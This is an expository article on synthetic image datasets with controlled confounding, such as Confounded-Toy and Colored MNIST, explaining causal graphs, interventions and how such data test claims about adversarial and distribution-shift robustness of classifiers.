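# Synthetic image datasets with controlled confounding, and how they are used to test claims about robustness

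## What a confounded image dataset is and why one builds it

A confounded image dataset is a collection of labelled pictures in which one visual property determines the label and another tends to accompany it. In the simplest cases, shape determines the label and colour accompanies it. For example, every picture of a triangle is labelled "triangle", and most of those pictures also contain a blue patch. Researchers generate the pictures with a program, choose how often the colour appears with the shape, train a classifier on the pictures, and check which property the classifier relies on.

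Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list. The ordinary way to train a classifier $f$ is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the $f$ with the lowest average error on the training set,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong predictions. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of fresh pictures from the same source. A high score shows that the classifier found some rule that works on pictures of this kind. Nobody can tell from the score whether the rule is about shape or about colour.

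Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem with a simple task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, use the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work equally well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, their network dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position. A convolutional network could not have learned that rule, because it handles all positions in much the same way, but it can learn to rely on colour. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, point out that when the colour of handwritten digits matches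 their class, the simplest rule is to count pixels of a given colour, which requires no notion of a digit's shape.

### Seeing a colour and setting it

To say exactly what "merely accompanies" means, one needs some vocabulary from the study of cause and effect. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and independent noise. In the notation of Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, each variable has an equation

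$$z_i = f_i(\epsilon_i, z_{\mathrm{pa}_i}),$$

where $z_{\mathrm{pa}_i}$ are the direct causes ("parents") of $z_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is its noise. A program that runs these equations in causal order produces data, which is why the formalism suits anybody who wants to make a dataset. The causal graph is the diagram of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable by hand: one deletes the variable's equation, puts a constant in its place and leaves all the other equations alone.

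A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries, but banning ice cream would not reduce burglaries. In an image dataset, the causal feature is the property that decides the label, and a confounded feature is one that correlates with the label without deciding it. This correlation is spurious, meaning that it disappears when someone intervenes to set the feature. Many papers call a confounded feature such as colour a "confounder", but strictly the term refers to the common cause of the feature and the label.

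A simple example dataset has three equally common classes: triangles, squares and circles. Each picture contains one shape and one coloured patch. For each picture, the program first picks a hidden template $U$ from three equally likely values. The template determines the shape and influences the patch's colour. The patch gets the class's own colour (blue for triangles, green for squares, red for circles) with probability 0.8, and each of the other two colours with probability 0.1. So $U$ is a confounder of colour and label.

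Suppose the program makes 3,000 pictures, 1,000 of each class. On average 800 triangles, 100 squares and 100 circles will have a blue patch. Somebody who picks out the blue pictures will therefore find that 80% of them show triangles:

$$P(\text{triangle}\mid\text{blue})=\frac{\frac13\cdot 0.8}{\frac13\cdot 0.8+\frac13\cdot 0.1+\frac13\cdot 0.1}=0.8.$$

Now run the program again, but paint every patch blue whatever the template. The joint distribution used to be $P(U)\,P(\text{shape}\mid U)\,P(\text{colour}\mid U)$. The intervention removes the last factor and touches nothing else, so 1,000 of the 3,000 pictures still show triangles, and

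$$P(\text{triangle}\mid do(\text{blue}))=\tfrac13.$$

The gap between the two answers, 0.8 − 1/3 ≈ 0.47, measures the confounding. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) likewise defines the confounding effect as the difference between $P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$, although its $X$ is the whole image and not a single patch.

The two numbers differ, though both concern blue patches, because one comes from filtering the pictures and the other from changing them. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes seeing as a passive filtering of the data that leaves the common causes uncontrolled. Keeping only the blue pictures also selects mostly pictures made from the triangle template, whereas painting the patches blue leaves the mix of templates unchanged.

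The size of the gap depends on the confounding strength, which is how closely colour follows class. If the class's own colour appears with probability $q$ and the other two share the rest equally, the gap is $q-\tfrac13$. It is zero when all three colours are equally likely in every class and 2/3 when every image has its class's own colour. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through a two-valued version of the latter case, where a common cause $U$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and both $X$ and $Y$ copy it. Seeing $X=1$ makes $Y=1$ certain, but setting $X=1$ leaves the probability of $Y=1$ at $p$.

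Empirical risk minimization (ERM) uses only observational ("seeing") data. In the training set, blue goes with triangles four times out of five, and nothing in the images shows that this association is different in kind from the fact that triangles have three corners.

### Two meanings of robustness

People call a classifier "robust" when it resists perturbations of its input or when it performs well under shifts in the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) distinguish these two senses in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Claims about confounding involve both.

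Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to a picture $x$, no larger than a budget $\epsilon$, that makes the classifier fail on $x+\delta$. The altered picture is then called an adversarial example. The usual budgets limit either the largest change to any one pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or the overall length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm). Small budgets are enough to cause errors. For example, an ordinary network that Tang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 94.42% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but only 0.04% under a ten-step attack that could shift each pixel value by at most 8/255.

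Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. There is no attacker in this case. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the goal as a low value of

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^{e}(f),$$

the error in the worst of all the environments $e$ (places, times, measuring conditions) where the classifier might have to work. Both definitions concern a worst case, but the attacker searches among tiny changes to one picture, while $R^{\text{OOD}}$ compares whole populations of pictures. A shift can also be large and perfectly visible. The accuracy of object detectors trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, falls by 40–45% on ObjectNet, whose pictures show household objects from unusual viewpoints, according to Moayeri, Banihashem and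 Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*.

Spurious correlation is a plausible cause of failures under distribution shift. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a network that learns to recognize cows from pictures taken mostly in green pastures and camels from pictures taken mostly in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. They illustrate the problem with a small calculation. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$, and let $Y$ cause $X_2$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in $Y$ and variance 1 in $X_2$. A least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. At $\sigma^2=10$, the cause gets a weight of about 0.09 and the effect about 0.91. This is the best prediction available as long as conditions stay the same. If $X_2$ is set to a million, however,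 $Y$ does not change, and the prediction is wrong by roughly 900,000. A rule that uses $X_1$ alone predicts less accurately under the original conditions, but its coefficient is 1 in every environment.

Tang and colleagues also use confounding to explain adversarial examples. In their example, a digit classifier recognises a "1" by its many vertical edges, so an attacker adds a few faint edges, which is much easier than redrawing the digit. More generally, they argue that a legitimate attack may not change what the picture shows, so it leaves $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ unchanged. If the prediction still changes, the change must have come through the difference between $P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(Y\mid do(X))$, which is the confounding effect. This conclusion follows only if the trained network computes those probabilities correctly. A network that had learned the right feature but fitted it badly, from too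 few examples, could also fail under attack, and some earlier accounts attribute adversarial examples to such poor fitting.

Geirhos and colleagues are more cautious and call adversarial examples "at least partly" a consequence of shortcuts, their word for rules that pass the standard test and fail elsewhere. Moayeri and colleagues call the claim that adversarial vulnerability is rooted in spurious correlations "incomplete". They tested twenty models on five benchmarks after adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data, and found that these models relied on image backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones did. If reliance on spurious features were the root of the vulnerability, training that reduces the vulnerability should have reduced the reliance too. They attribute the increase to the attacker having to spread a fixed budget more thinly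 when a model draws on more features. In their linear analysis, this holds generally for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, which let the attacker change every feature at once without having to change any of them less, it holds only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the causal ones.

This trade-off has exceptions. Wang and colleagues used artificial data with a causal feature that always matched the label and a spurious feature that matched it with a probability they could set. When the spurious correlation was moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of the training data made the classifier depend less on the spurious feature. They had the same effect under a very strong correlation, provided that the causal feature was easy to pick up. One kind of robustness can therefore rise or fall as the other improves, so measuring one gives little information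 about the other.

### Why the images are generated

All these theories concern a feature that the label does not depend on, and photographs are a poor place to test them. Nobody has a list of the confounders behind a collection of photographs. Grass behind cows is easy to notice, but Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns, nearly invisible to people, that networks also exploit, and they add that larger datasets do not get rid of such opportunities. Without the list, the standard correction is out of reach. If $c$ stands for the values of the confounder, the effect of setting $x$ is

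$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_{c}P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c),$$

and every term requires somebody to have recorded $c$.

One also cannot set a confounder in an existing photograph. To learn whether the grass mattered, one would want a picture of the same cow, in the same pose and light, on sand. Generative networks do not supply such a picture automatically. Sauer and Geiger note that a standard image-generating network, trained on data in which all the zeros are red, cannot produce a green zero. They solved this by building separate components for an object's shape, texture and background and recombining them, but they had to assume the causal structure in advance and rely heavily on pretrained networks.

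A hand-written generator avoids these difficulties because its author wrote the causal model. Its variables are "shape" and "colour", whereas a photograph provides only pixels, and Arjovsky and colleagues find it awkward to assume any meaningful causal graph over pixels. Intervening means changing one line of code. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) follows the usual arrangement of making two versions of each dataset. In the confounded version, a hidden $U$ influences both the variable of interest and the outcome. In the second version, that variable is independent of $U$ and the rest of the construction stays the same. Models train only on the confounded version, and the second serves as the reference for what intervention would have produced.

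Whoever builds a generator also decides how strong the correlation is. In the synthetic sets of *CENDRe* (2026), an irrelevant extra shape appears in 40% of one class and 60% of the other, in the reverse proportions, or equally often in both. When it appears equally often, it carries no information about the label, so any remaining effect has another source. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red and green, is a harsher case. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes it as a dataset where the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time and colour predicts the label better during training. A classifier that follows colour there is doing what empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains it to do. A classifier that follows colour in the triangle example fails in a different and more puzzling way, because shape predicts the label perfectly there and the classifier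 uses a less accurate rule instead.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of control to test whether a network uses features because they predict the label well (predictivity) or because they are easy to extract (availability). The images contained a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the class. The researchers varied predictivity through the reliability of the hint and, separately, availability through the size of the shape. They then compared the trained network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error for the given data, because even an ideal classifier should make some use of the weaker hint when the two correlate. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was larger and the hints were equally reliable. When the circle was four times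 the size of the square, it did so even when the circle's hint was less reliable. In photographs, size and reliability vary together with many other properties, and the researchers could not have computed the optimal rule.

This is a claim about a mechanism, namely that greater size is enough, under stated conditions, to shift a network towards a less predictive feature. Generated images are well suited to testing such claims, and one clear counterexample can refute a general theory, such as the theory that networks always prefer the most predictive feature. Tang and colleagues built their Confounded-Toy dataset (CToy), which contains triangles, squares, circles and small coloured blocks, to test another claim of this type, that an attacker can fool a network by tampering with a confounded feature.

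Generated images alone cannot show how common a mechanism is in the world. The 0.8 in the triangle example, for instance, is a chosen value, not an estimate. To find out how often photographs contain a large, easy and misleading feature, or what share of real adversarial examples exploits one, researchers have to examine photographs, as Moayeri and colleagues did with backgrounds. Some recent work combines the two approaches. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods on synthetic and real data, and for all but one of its datasets the experimenters fixed how the confounded feature was distributed across the two classes. This gives them real images with a known correlation, though they still chose that correlation themselves.

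## Drawing the causal graph: where the link between colour and label comes from

In the triangle example, a hidden template links colour to class by influencing both. The same link could arise in other ways, and the designer of a dataset has to choose one, because the program needs an equation for every variable. For the coloured shapes the equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
U &:= N_U && \text{hidden template}\\
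S &:= f_S(U,N_S) && \text{shape}\\
K &:= f_K(U,N_K) && \text{colour}\\
Y &:= S && \text{label}\\
L &:= N_L && \text{position}\\
X &:= g(S,K,L,N_X) && \text{image}
\end{aligned}
$$

The $N$ terms are independent noise and $g$ is the drawing routine. In the example, $f_S$ copies the template and $f_K$ returns the class's own colour four times out of five. No arrow runs from $K$ to $Y$. They are connected only through the template, $K\leftarrow U\rightarrow S\rightarrow Y$, so this is a common-source graph. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same structure for handwritten digits with a coloured foreground and background. Hidden causes influence the digit's shape and both colours, but only the shape causes the label.

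### Four graphs behind the same data

The class could also cause the colour directly. The program would then draw a shape, record its label and choose the colour based on that label, $K:=f_K(Y,N_K)$. Colored MNIST, by Arjovsky and colleagues, works this way. Its program derives a label from the digit, flips some labels at random and chooses the colour based on the resulting label.

For the triangles, either program produces these counts on average in 3,000 pictures:

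| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Square | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Circle | 100 | 100 | 800 |

A program in which the class causes the colour can produce the same joint distribution of shape and colour as one in which a common source sets both. Any such distribution factorises as $P(S)\,P(K\mid S)$, so the first program can sample the shape from $P(S)$ and then the colour from $P(K\mid S)$, the colour frequencies within each class. Both programs pass shape and colour to the same drawing routine, so their images also have the same distribution, and the programs can't be told apart from training data, however much there is.

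They give different answers once somebody sets the shape by hand. If every picture must show a triangle, the common-source program still paints only a third of the patches blue, because the templates have not changed. The other program paints 80% of them blue. Observed frequencies only confine such an answer to a range. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, use a bound due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

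$$P(x,y)\;\le\;P(y\mid do(x))\;\le\;P(x,y)+1-P(x).$$

With $x$ = triangle and $y$ = blue, this gives a range from 0.27 to 0.93, which contains both 1/3 and 0.8. Fitting a model several times does not narrow the range, even if the estimates are close together. In an experiment with coloured digits, *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* trained one causal image generator repeatedly from different random starts. The estimates clustered near a single point, well inside much wider bounds.

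In a third kind of graph, colour partly causes the label. Suppose the program draws shape and colour independently, and a careless annotator copies the colour's class with probability 0.7 and the shape otherwise. Then a share of $0.7+0.3\cdot\frac13=0.8$ of the blue pictures are labelled "triangle", so the table of colours and labels is the same as before. Checking the shapes reveals the problem, because about 47% of the labels contradict the shape in the picture. But if every triangle is blue, every square green and every circle red, labels computed from colour and from shape are identical, so checking the shapes can't show which one the annotator used.

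Selection can also produce the link. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, give the example of pet photographs. People photograph dogs outside on walks and cats at home on the sofa. Both animals go in and out, so the link between animal and background comes from which pictures people take. This is selection bias, also known as collider bias because two arrows collide at the variable for whether a picture enters the dataset. The coloured shapes can be selected in the same way from 7,200 pictures in which shape and colour are independent, with 800 for each of the nine combinations. Keeping every picture whose colour matches its class and one in eight of the rest leaves 3,000 pictures, with exactly the counts in the table.

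The next table shows what happens in each case when somebody intervenes on the program.

| Graph | Label "triangle" among blue pictures | The same after painting every patch blue | Blue patches after making every shape a triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common source | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Class causes colour | 80% | 33% | 80% |
| Colour partly causes label | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Selection, filter running | 80% | 80% | 80% |
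| Selection, filter off | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Painting the patches does not distinguish a common source from a class that causes colour. Neither does making triangle templates more common, since blue patches become more common in both cases. A test of whether a classifier relies on colour does not need to distinguish these two graphs, because test pictures with randomised colours look the same under both. Selection and a common source also give the same results under both interventions once the filter is off, but the unfiltered pictures distinguish them, because under selection the correlation disappears without the filter.

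Data from several environments can sometimes replace an intervention. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that independence tests can determine whether the link between colour and label comes from selection, from the class causing the colour, or from a hidden common cause. This requires that all the spurious attributes are recorded, that they are all linked to the label in the same way, and that the causal features do not vary with the environment. If the causal features do vary, the tests are not enough, and identifying the source of the link requires knowing how the data were generated.

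The amount of confounding also depends on the graph. Reddy and colleagues compare the distribution of colour after observing the shape with its distribution after setting the shape, do the same with shape and colour swapped, and add the two discrepancies. If shape and colour have a common source, the sum is twice their mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). For the table above, that sum is 1.33 bits. If the class causes the colour, setting the shape gives the same colour distribution as observing it, so one discrepancy is zero and the sum for the same table is 0.66 bits.

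### Three things called Y

In the equations above, $Y$ is the label stored with the picture. Other authors use $Y$ for the true class or for the model's prediction, which partly explains a long-running disagreement about whether shape causes the label or the class causes the shape.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) accepts both views of the causal direction between shape and label. Someone who means to write a 7 produces a certain shape, so the true class causes the shape. An annotator who later sees the shape writes down "7", so the shape causes the label. The dataset usually contains only the annotator's label. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) adopts the second view for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It treats the label as a person's answer to whether the image contains a 7, and the labelling as an experiment in which the image is the cause.

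The causal direction between input and label affects whether unlabelled data, such as digit images without labels, can help in training. *From Dependence to Causation* calls predicting an effect from its cause a causal learning problem, and predicting a cause from its effect an anticausal one. If the distribution of the causes carries no information about the mechanism that turns them into effects, extra unlabelled inputs don't help in a causal problem but may help in an anticausal one.

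*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tries to find the causal direction from the data. It tests which pairs of features become more dependent on each other once the label is held fixed. Two features that both cause the label do, and under the method's assumptions other pairs do not. The test needs at least two causal features, so it would not work on the triangles, which have one. For generated images, the direction can be read from the code without a test, since the template comes first, then the shape, then the label.

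The model's prediction, often written $\hat Y$, has different causes from the label. Reddy and colleagues draw the two separately in their graph, where colour never causes the label but affects the image and can affect $\hat Y$ through it. An arrow from colour to $Y$ is therefore wrong for the triangle dataset if $Y$ means the label, but if $Y$ means the prediction, the arrow is a claim about a particular trained network and may well be true.

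### Why the graph matters for judging methods

A benchmark's causal graph can affect whether a training method shows an advantage. In Colored MNIST the label causes the colour, but Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that many human-labelled datasets may contain no features caused by the label. They therefore built three more versions, in which the correlation between colour and label came from selection, from a hidden common cause, or from a common cause together with the label's effect on colour. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. IRM did much better on the original and on both versions with a common cause, where ERM performed poorly however much data it had. Neither method had a clear advantage on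 the selection version.

Dropping pictures according to their shape and colour does not change how the label depends on the two, so ERM with enough data can learn to use shape alone. In the other versions, the label contains random errors, and colour carries information about those errors that shape does not. Using colour therefore helps ERM predict the training labels even with unlimited data. The triangle example has no label errors, so an ideal learner could ignore colour whether the correlation comes from a template, from the class or from selection.

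The graph matters even more when a method has a causal assumption built into its training objective. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a strict requirement. Let $X(k)$ be the picture that would have resulted if the colour had been $k$ and everything else had stayed the same, including the noise. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to colour if

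$$f(X(k))=f(X(k'))\quad\text{for all colours }k,k',$$

except perhaps on a set of pictures with probability zero. In ordinary data nobody has both pictures. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every invariant classifier must satisfy and that one can check from images, labels and recorded colours:

- If the class causes the image, $f(X)$ must be independent of $K$ given $Y$.
- If the image causes the label, and a hidden common cause but no selection links colour to label, $f(X)$ must be independent of $K$.
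- If the image causes the label, and selection but no common cause links the two, $f(X)$ must again be independent of $K$ given $Y$. This case also requires a "purely spurious" link: once shape and colour are known, the rest of the image adds nothing about the label.

Developers can enforce either condition by penalising differences in the classifier's outputs between colours, measured over all pictures or within each class.

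The condition that $f(X)$ be independent of $K$ relies on shape and colour being independent in the data, so the hidden cause has to act on the label directly and not through the shape. The template violates this assumption. Veitch and colleagues name a common cause of shape and colour as the main limitation of their work and warn that their procedure then discards more information than it should.

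If a developer takes "confounded" to mean the second condition and enforces it exactly, accuracy on the triangle example can be at most 53%. The classifier must then answer "triangle" equally often for blue, green and red pictures. If it divides its answers evenly among the classes, it labels 333 of the 1,000 blue pictures as triangles, so it can correctly label at most 333 triangles, 100 squares and 100 circles. No other division gives higher accuracy. Even reaching 53% requires the classifier to use colour, because it must mislabel 467 blue triangles while labelling all the green ones correctly. A classifier that uses only shape can meet the condition only by giving the same mix of answers for every shape, which makes it right one time in three. The within-class condition does not reduce accuracy here, because a perfect shape classifier always gives the same answer within a class and therefore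 meets it.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a dataset contains only triangles and squares, with shape and colour independent. Each picture belongs to a hidden batch, which determines whether its ink is blue or green. The annotator labels half of the pictures by shape and gives the other half their batch's usual label, "triangle" for blue and "square" for green. Shape and colour each agree with the label 75% of the time. The second condition is correct for this graph, and a shape classifier satisfies it. But the shape classifier fails the within-class condition, because among the pictures labelled "triangle", all the green ones show triangles and only two-thirds of the blue ones do. The most accurate classifier that passes the within-class condition follows the shape in only three-quarters of the pictures where shape and colour point to different labels. Its training accuracy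 is 75%, the same as the shape classifier's, so training accuracy does not reveal the mistake. If the two batches swap inks, its accuracy falls to 62.5%, while the shape classifier's stays at 75%.

Experiments with trained networks support this. Kaur and colleagues used small NORB, a set of images of toy objects, and made the lighting depend on the object's category. Training with the condition that fitted this graph, independence given both the label and the environment, gave 85.4% accuracy in a new environment. Leaving out the environment gave 79.7%, leaving out the label 76.2%, and leaving out both 72.7%. Ordinary training gave 65.5%, so even the wrong conditions helped at these settings, but accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers increased the weight of the penalty for a wrong condition. The environment mattered because each one contained different toys. Arjovsky and colleagues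 similarly note that matching a model's outputs across environments within each class could work in principle on Colored MNIST, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

Kaur and colleagues also prove that no single independence condition is right for every kind of link between label and attribute. In their "confounded" case, as in that of Veitch and colleagues, a hidden cause affects the label but not the shape, so the independence condition prescribed for that case would be wrong for the triangles.

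Veitch and colleagues ran their own tests on text. They altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that these words carried information about the score. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels when the model was trained with the penalty that matched the causal graph. With the other penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty severely reduced accuracy. In a second experiment, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in reviews. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than using no penalty.

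Meeting the correct independence condition still does not guarantee invariance. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that for binary classifiers, no set of independence conditions limits how often a change of colour would change the prediction. Their argument can be adapted to coloured shapes. Suppose half the shapes of each colour are triangles and half are squares, and a classifier predicts "triangle" for blue triangles and green squares and "square" for the rest. It predicts each shape half the time for either colour, so its predictions are independent of colour, but switching the colour of any picture reverses the prediction. Researchers can detect this by recolouring generated images, which is a good reason to use such images to check methods that enforce only the independence condition.

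### A checklist for reading another author's graph

- Find out what $Y$ stands for. In the graph of Tang and colleagues it is the model's prediction, whereas Mao and colleagues use it for the annotator's label and draw an arrow from the image to it.
- Check what the word "confounder" refers to. Darlow and colleagues call the background a "confounding signal", although their graph links it to the class by selection and contains no common cause.
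- Follow the arrows out of any hidden cause. If one leads to the shape, the shape itself correlates with colour, and a penalty on all such correlation will punish a good classifier.
- See whether the label has errors that the shape cannot explain. If colour helps to predict them, even an ideal learner will use colour.
- Trust the arrows over the words "causal" and "anti-causal". *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) defines causal learning as predicting causes from effects, the reverse of the usual definition, although its graph of Colored MNIST has the ordinary anticausal form, with an arrow from label to image.
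- Look at which variable the author sets by intervention. Reddy and colleagues treat cutting and pasting patches between images as an intervention on the whole image, and point out that each patch keeps its old combination of shape and colour. Setting the shape alone breaks that link.

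## Setting the probabilities: how well colour and shape predict the label

Two programs with the same causal graph can pose very different learning problems, depending on the probabilities in their equations. With three classes, if colour matches the class in 40% of the pictures, a classifier gains little by using it, but if colour matches in 99%, a classifier that uses only colour will seem nearly perfect. To interpret an experiment, readers therefore need to know the best accuracy a classifier could reach with each feature alone and with both together. For generated images, the designer's settings determine these accuracies.

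### Confounded-Toy: certain shapes, noisy colours

Tang and colleagues made 10,000 training pictures for CToy, 1,000 for validation (checking settings during development) and 1,000 for testing. Each is a colour picture of 64×64 pixels that shows a triangle, a square or a circle, and the class fixes the shape without exception. The pictures also contain coloured blocks of 4×4 pixels. The program draws the colour of each block at random, with probabilities that depend on the class:

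| Class | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Square | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Circle | 10% | 10% | 80% |

In their general theory, Tang and colleagues draw arrows from the confounding pattern $C$ to the picture $X$ and the prediction $Y$, and from $X$ to $Y$. In CToy, $C$ is the colour of the blocks, and the arrow from $C$ to $Y$ represents an association that the network has learned.

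The triangle example has the same probabilities but only one coloured patch per picture. CToy's pictures evidently contain several blocks, since Tang and colleagues mention pictures in which rare colours dominate, but they do not state how many. The number matters because one block is 80% reliable, and several blocks together can be much more reliable.

Suppose the three classes are equally common and the program colours each block independently. A blue block is eight times as likely in a triangle picture as in a square picture (0.8 against 0.1), and a green block is eight times as likely in a square picture. If blue leads green by $m$ blocks, the odds of a triangle against a square are therefore $8^m$ to 1. The best rule for somebody who sees only the blocks is to choose the class of the most common colour and to guess when colours tie. With three blocks, this rule is right whenever at least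 two have the class's own colour, and a third of the time when all three colours appear:

$$0.8^3+3\cdot 0.8^2\cdot 0.2+\tfrac13\cdot 6\cdot 0.8\cdot 0.1\cdot 0.1=0.512+0.384+0.016=0.912.$$

The same calculation for other numbers of blocks gives:

| Blocks per picture | Accuracy from colour alone | Expected errors in 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 91.2% | 880 |
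| 5 | 96.1% | 387 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 42 |

Adding a second block does not improve accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. Accuracy climbs quickly as more blocks are added. Tang and colleagues argue that learning the colours would significantly harm generalisation, since some pictures will always be dominated by rare colours. This is true with one block, but with ten, a wrong colour is strictly the most common in only about two pictures per thousand, so a classifier that used only colour would lose almost no accuracy on an ordinary test set. If all the blocks in a picture shared a single random draw, however, ten would predict the label no better than one.

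To get a colour-only accuracy of 80% with several blocks, a designer has to make each block's colour less reliable. With five blocks, each should take its class's own colour about 62% of the time.

None of this affects the Bayes-optimal classifier for the whole image. Every image of a triangle is labelled "triangle", whatever the blocks look like, so this classifier reaches 100% accuracy by using shape and ignoring colour.

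### Colored MNIST: a noisy digit and a better colour

In Colored MNIST even a perfect reader of shapes gets a quarter of the labels wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues construct each example in four steps:

1. Give digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$.
3. Copy $y$ to a colour variable $z$, and flip $z$ with probability $p^e$, which depends on the environment $e$.
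4. Colour the digit red if $z=1$ and green if $z=0$.

The flip probability $p^e$ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in training, but 10% of the time at test. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the dataset, reports 30,000 pictures in each training environment and 10,000 for testing. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the original network takes each picture as two colour channels of 14×14 pixels, or 392 numbers.

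*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) treats both flip probabilities as free parameters and points out that an image carries exactly the same information as the digit's shape and colour together. Finding the best classifier therefore only requires choosing which label to predict for each combination of digit and colour.

By itself, the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour by itself reaches 80% and 90% in the two training environments, or 85% when they are pooled in equal parts. When digit and colour point to the same label, any sensible classifier gives that label. When they conflict, the odds in favour of colour are

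$$\frac{P(y=\text{colour's label})}{P(y=\text{digit's label})}=\frac{0.85}{0.15}\cdot\frac{0.25}{0.75}=\frac{5.67}{3}\approx 1.9.$$

The Bayes-optimal rule for the pooled training data therefore follows colour whenever colour and digit conflict, and its accuracy is 85%, the same as using colour alone. The digit affects only how confident the classifier should be, which is 94% when digit and colour agree and 65% when they conflict. Training on either environment separately would lead to the same rule, because colour's odds of predicting the label correctly are 4 to 1 in one and 9 to 1 in the other, both better than the digit's 3 to 1.

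The price of this rule appears at test. Let colour match the label with probability $q$, and let a classifier follow colour in a share $t$ of the conflicts and the digit in the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.75+t\,(q-0.75).$$

At $q=0.85$, following colour in more conflicts raises the score a little. At $q=0.1$, it lowers the score from 75% when $t=0$ to 10% when $t=1$. The ordinary network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained scored 17.1% at test, which corresponds to following colour in about 89% of conflicts. It scored 87.4% on its training pictures, which is higher than it could expect to score from digit and colour alone, so it had probably memorised some pictures along with their flipped labels.

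A classifier whose accuracy has to hold up however colour is distributed can score at most 75%. A rule that always gives the opposite of the colour's label would score 90% in the test environment, so 75% is not the best possible test score, although it is often treated as such. A test score clearly above 75% suggests that the classifier exploits the reversed colours, for instance because somebody chose its settings by looking at test results. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) reports average accuracies on Colored MNIST between 32.96% and 69.66%. If its version of the dataset keeps the original label noise, the best of these is about five points below what shape alone allows.

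### Two regimes

The counts below show this contrast in the number of pictures that support each feature. They are expected values, with one block per picture in CToy and 30,000 pictures in each training environment of Colored MNIST.

| Training pictures | CToy, one block | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree, label agrees with both | 8,000 | 38,250 |
| Shape and colour agree, label contradicts both | 0 | 2,250 |
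| Shape and colour conflict, label follows shape | 2,000 | 6,750 |
| Shape and colour conflict, label follows colour | 0 | 12,750 |

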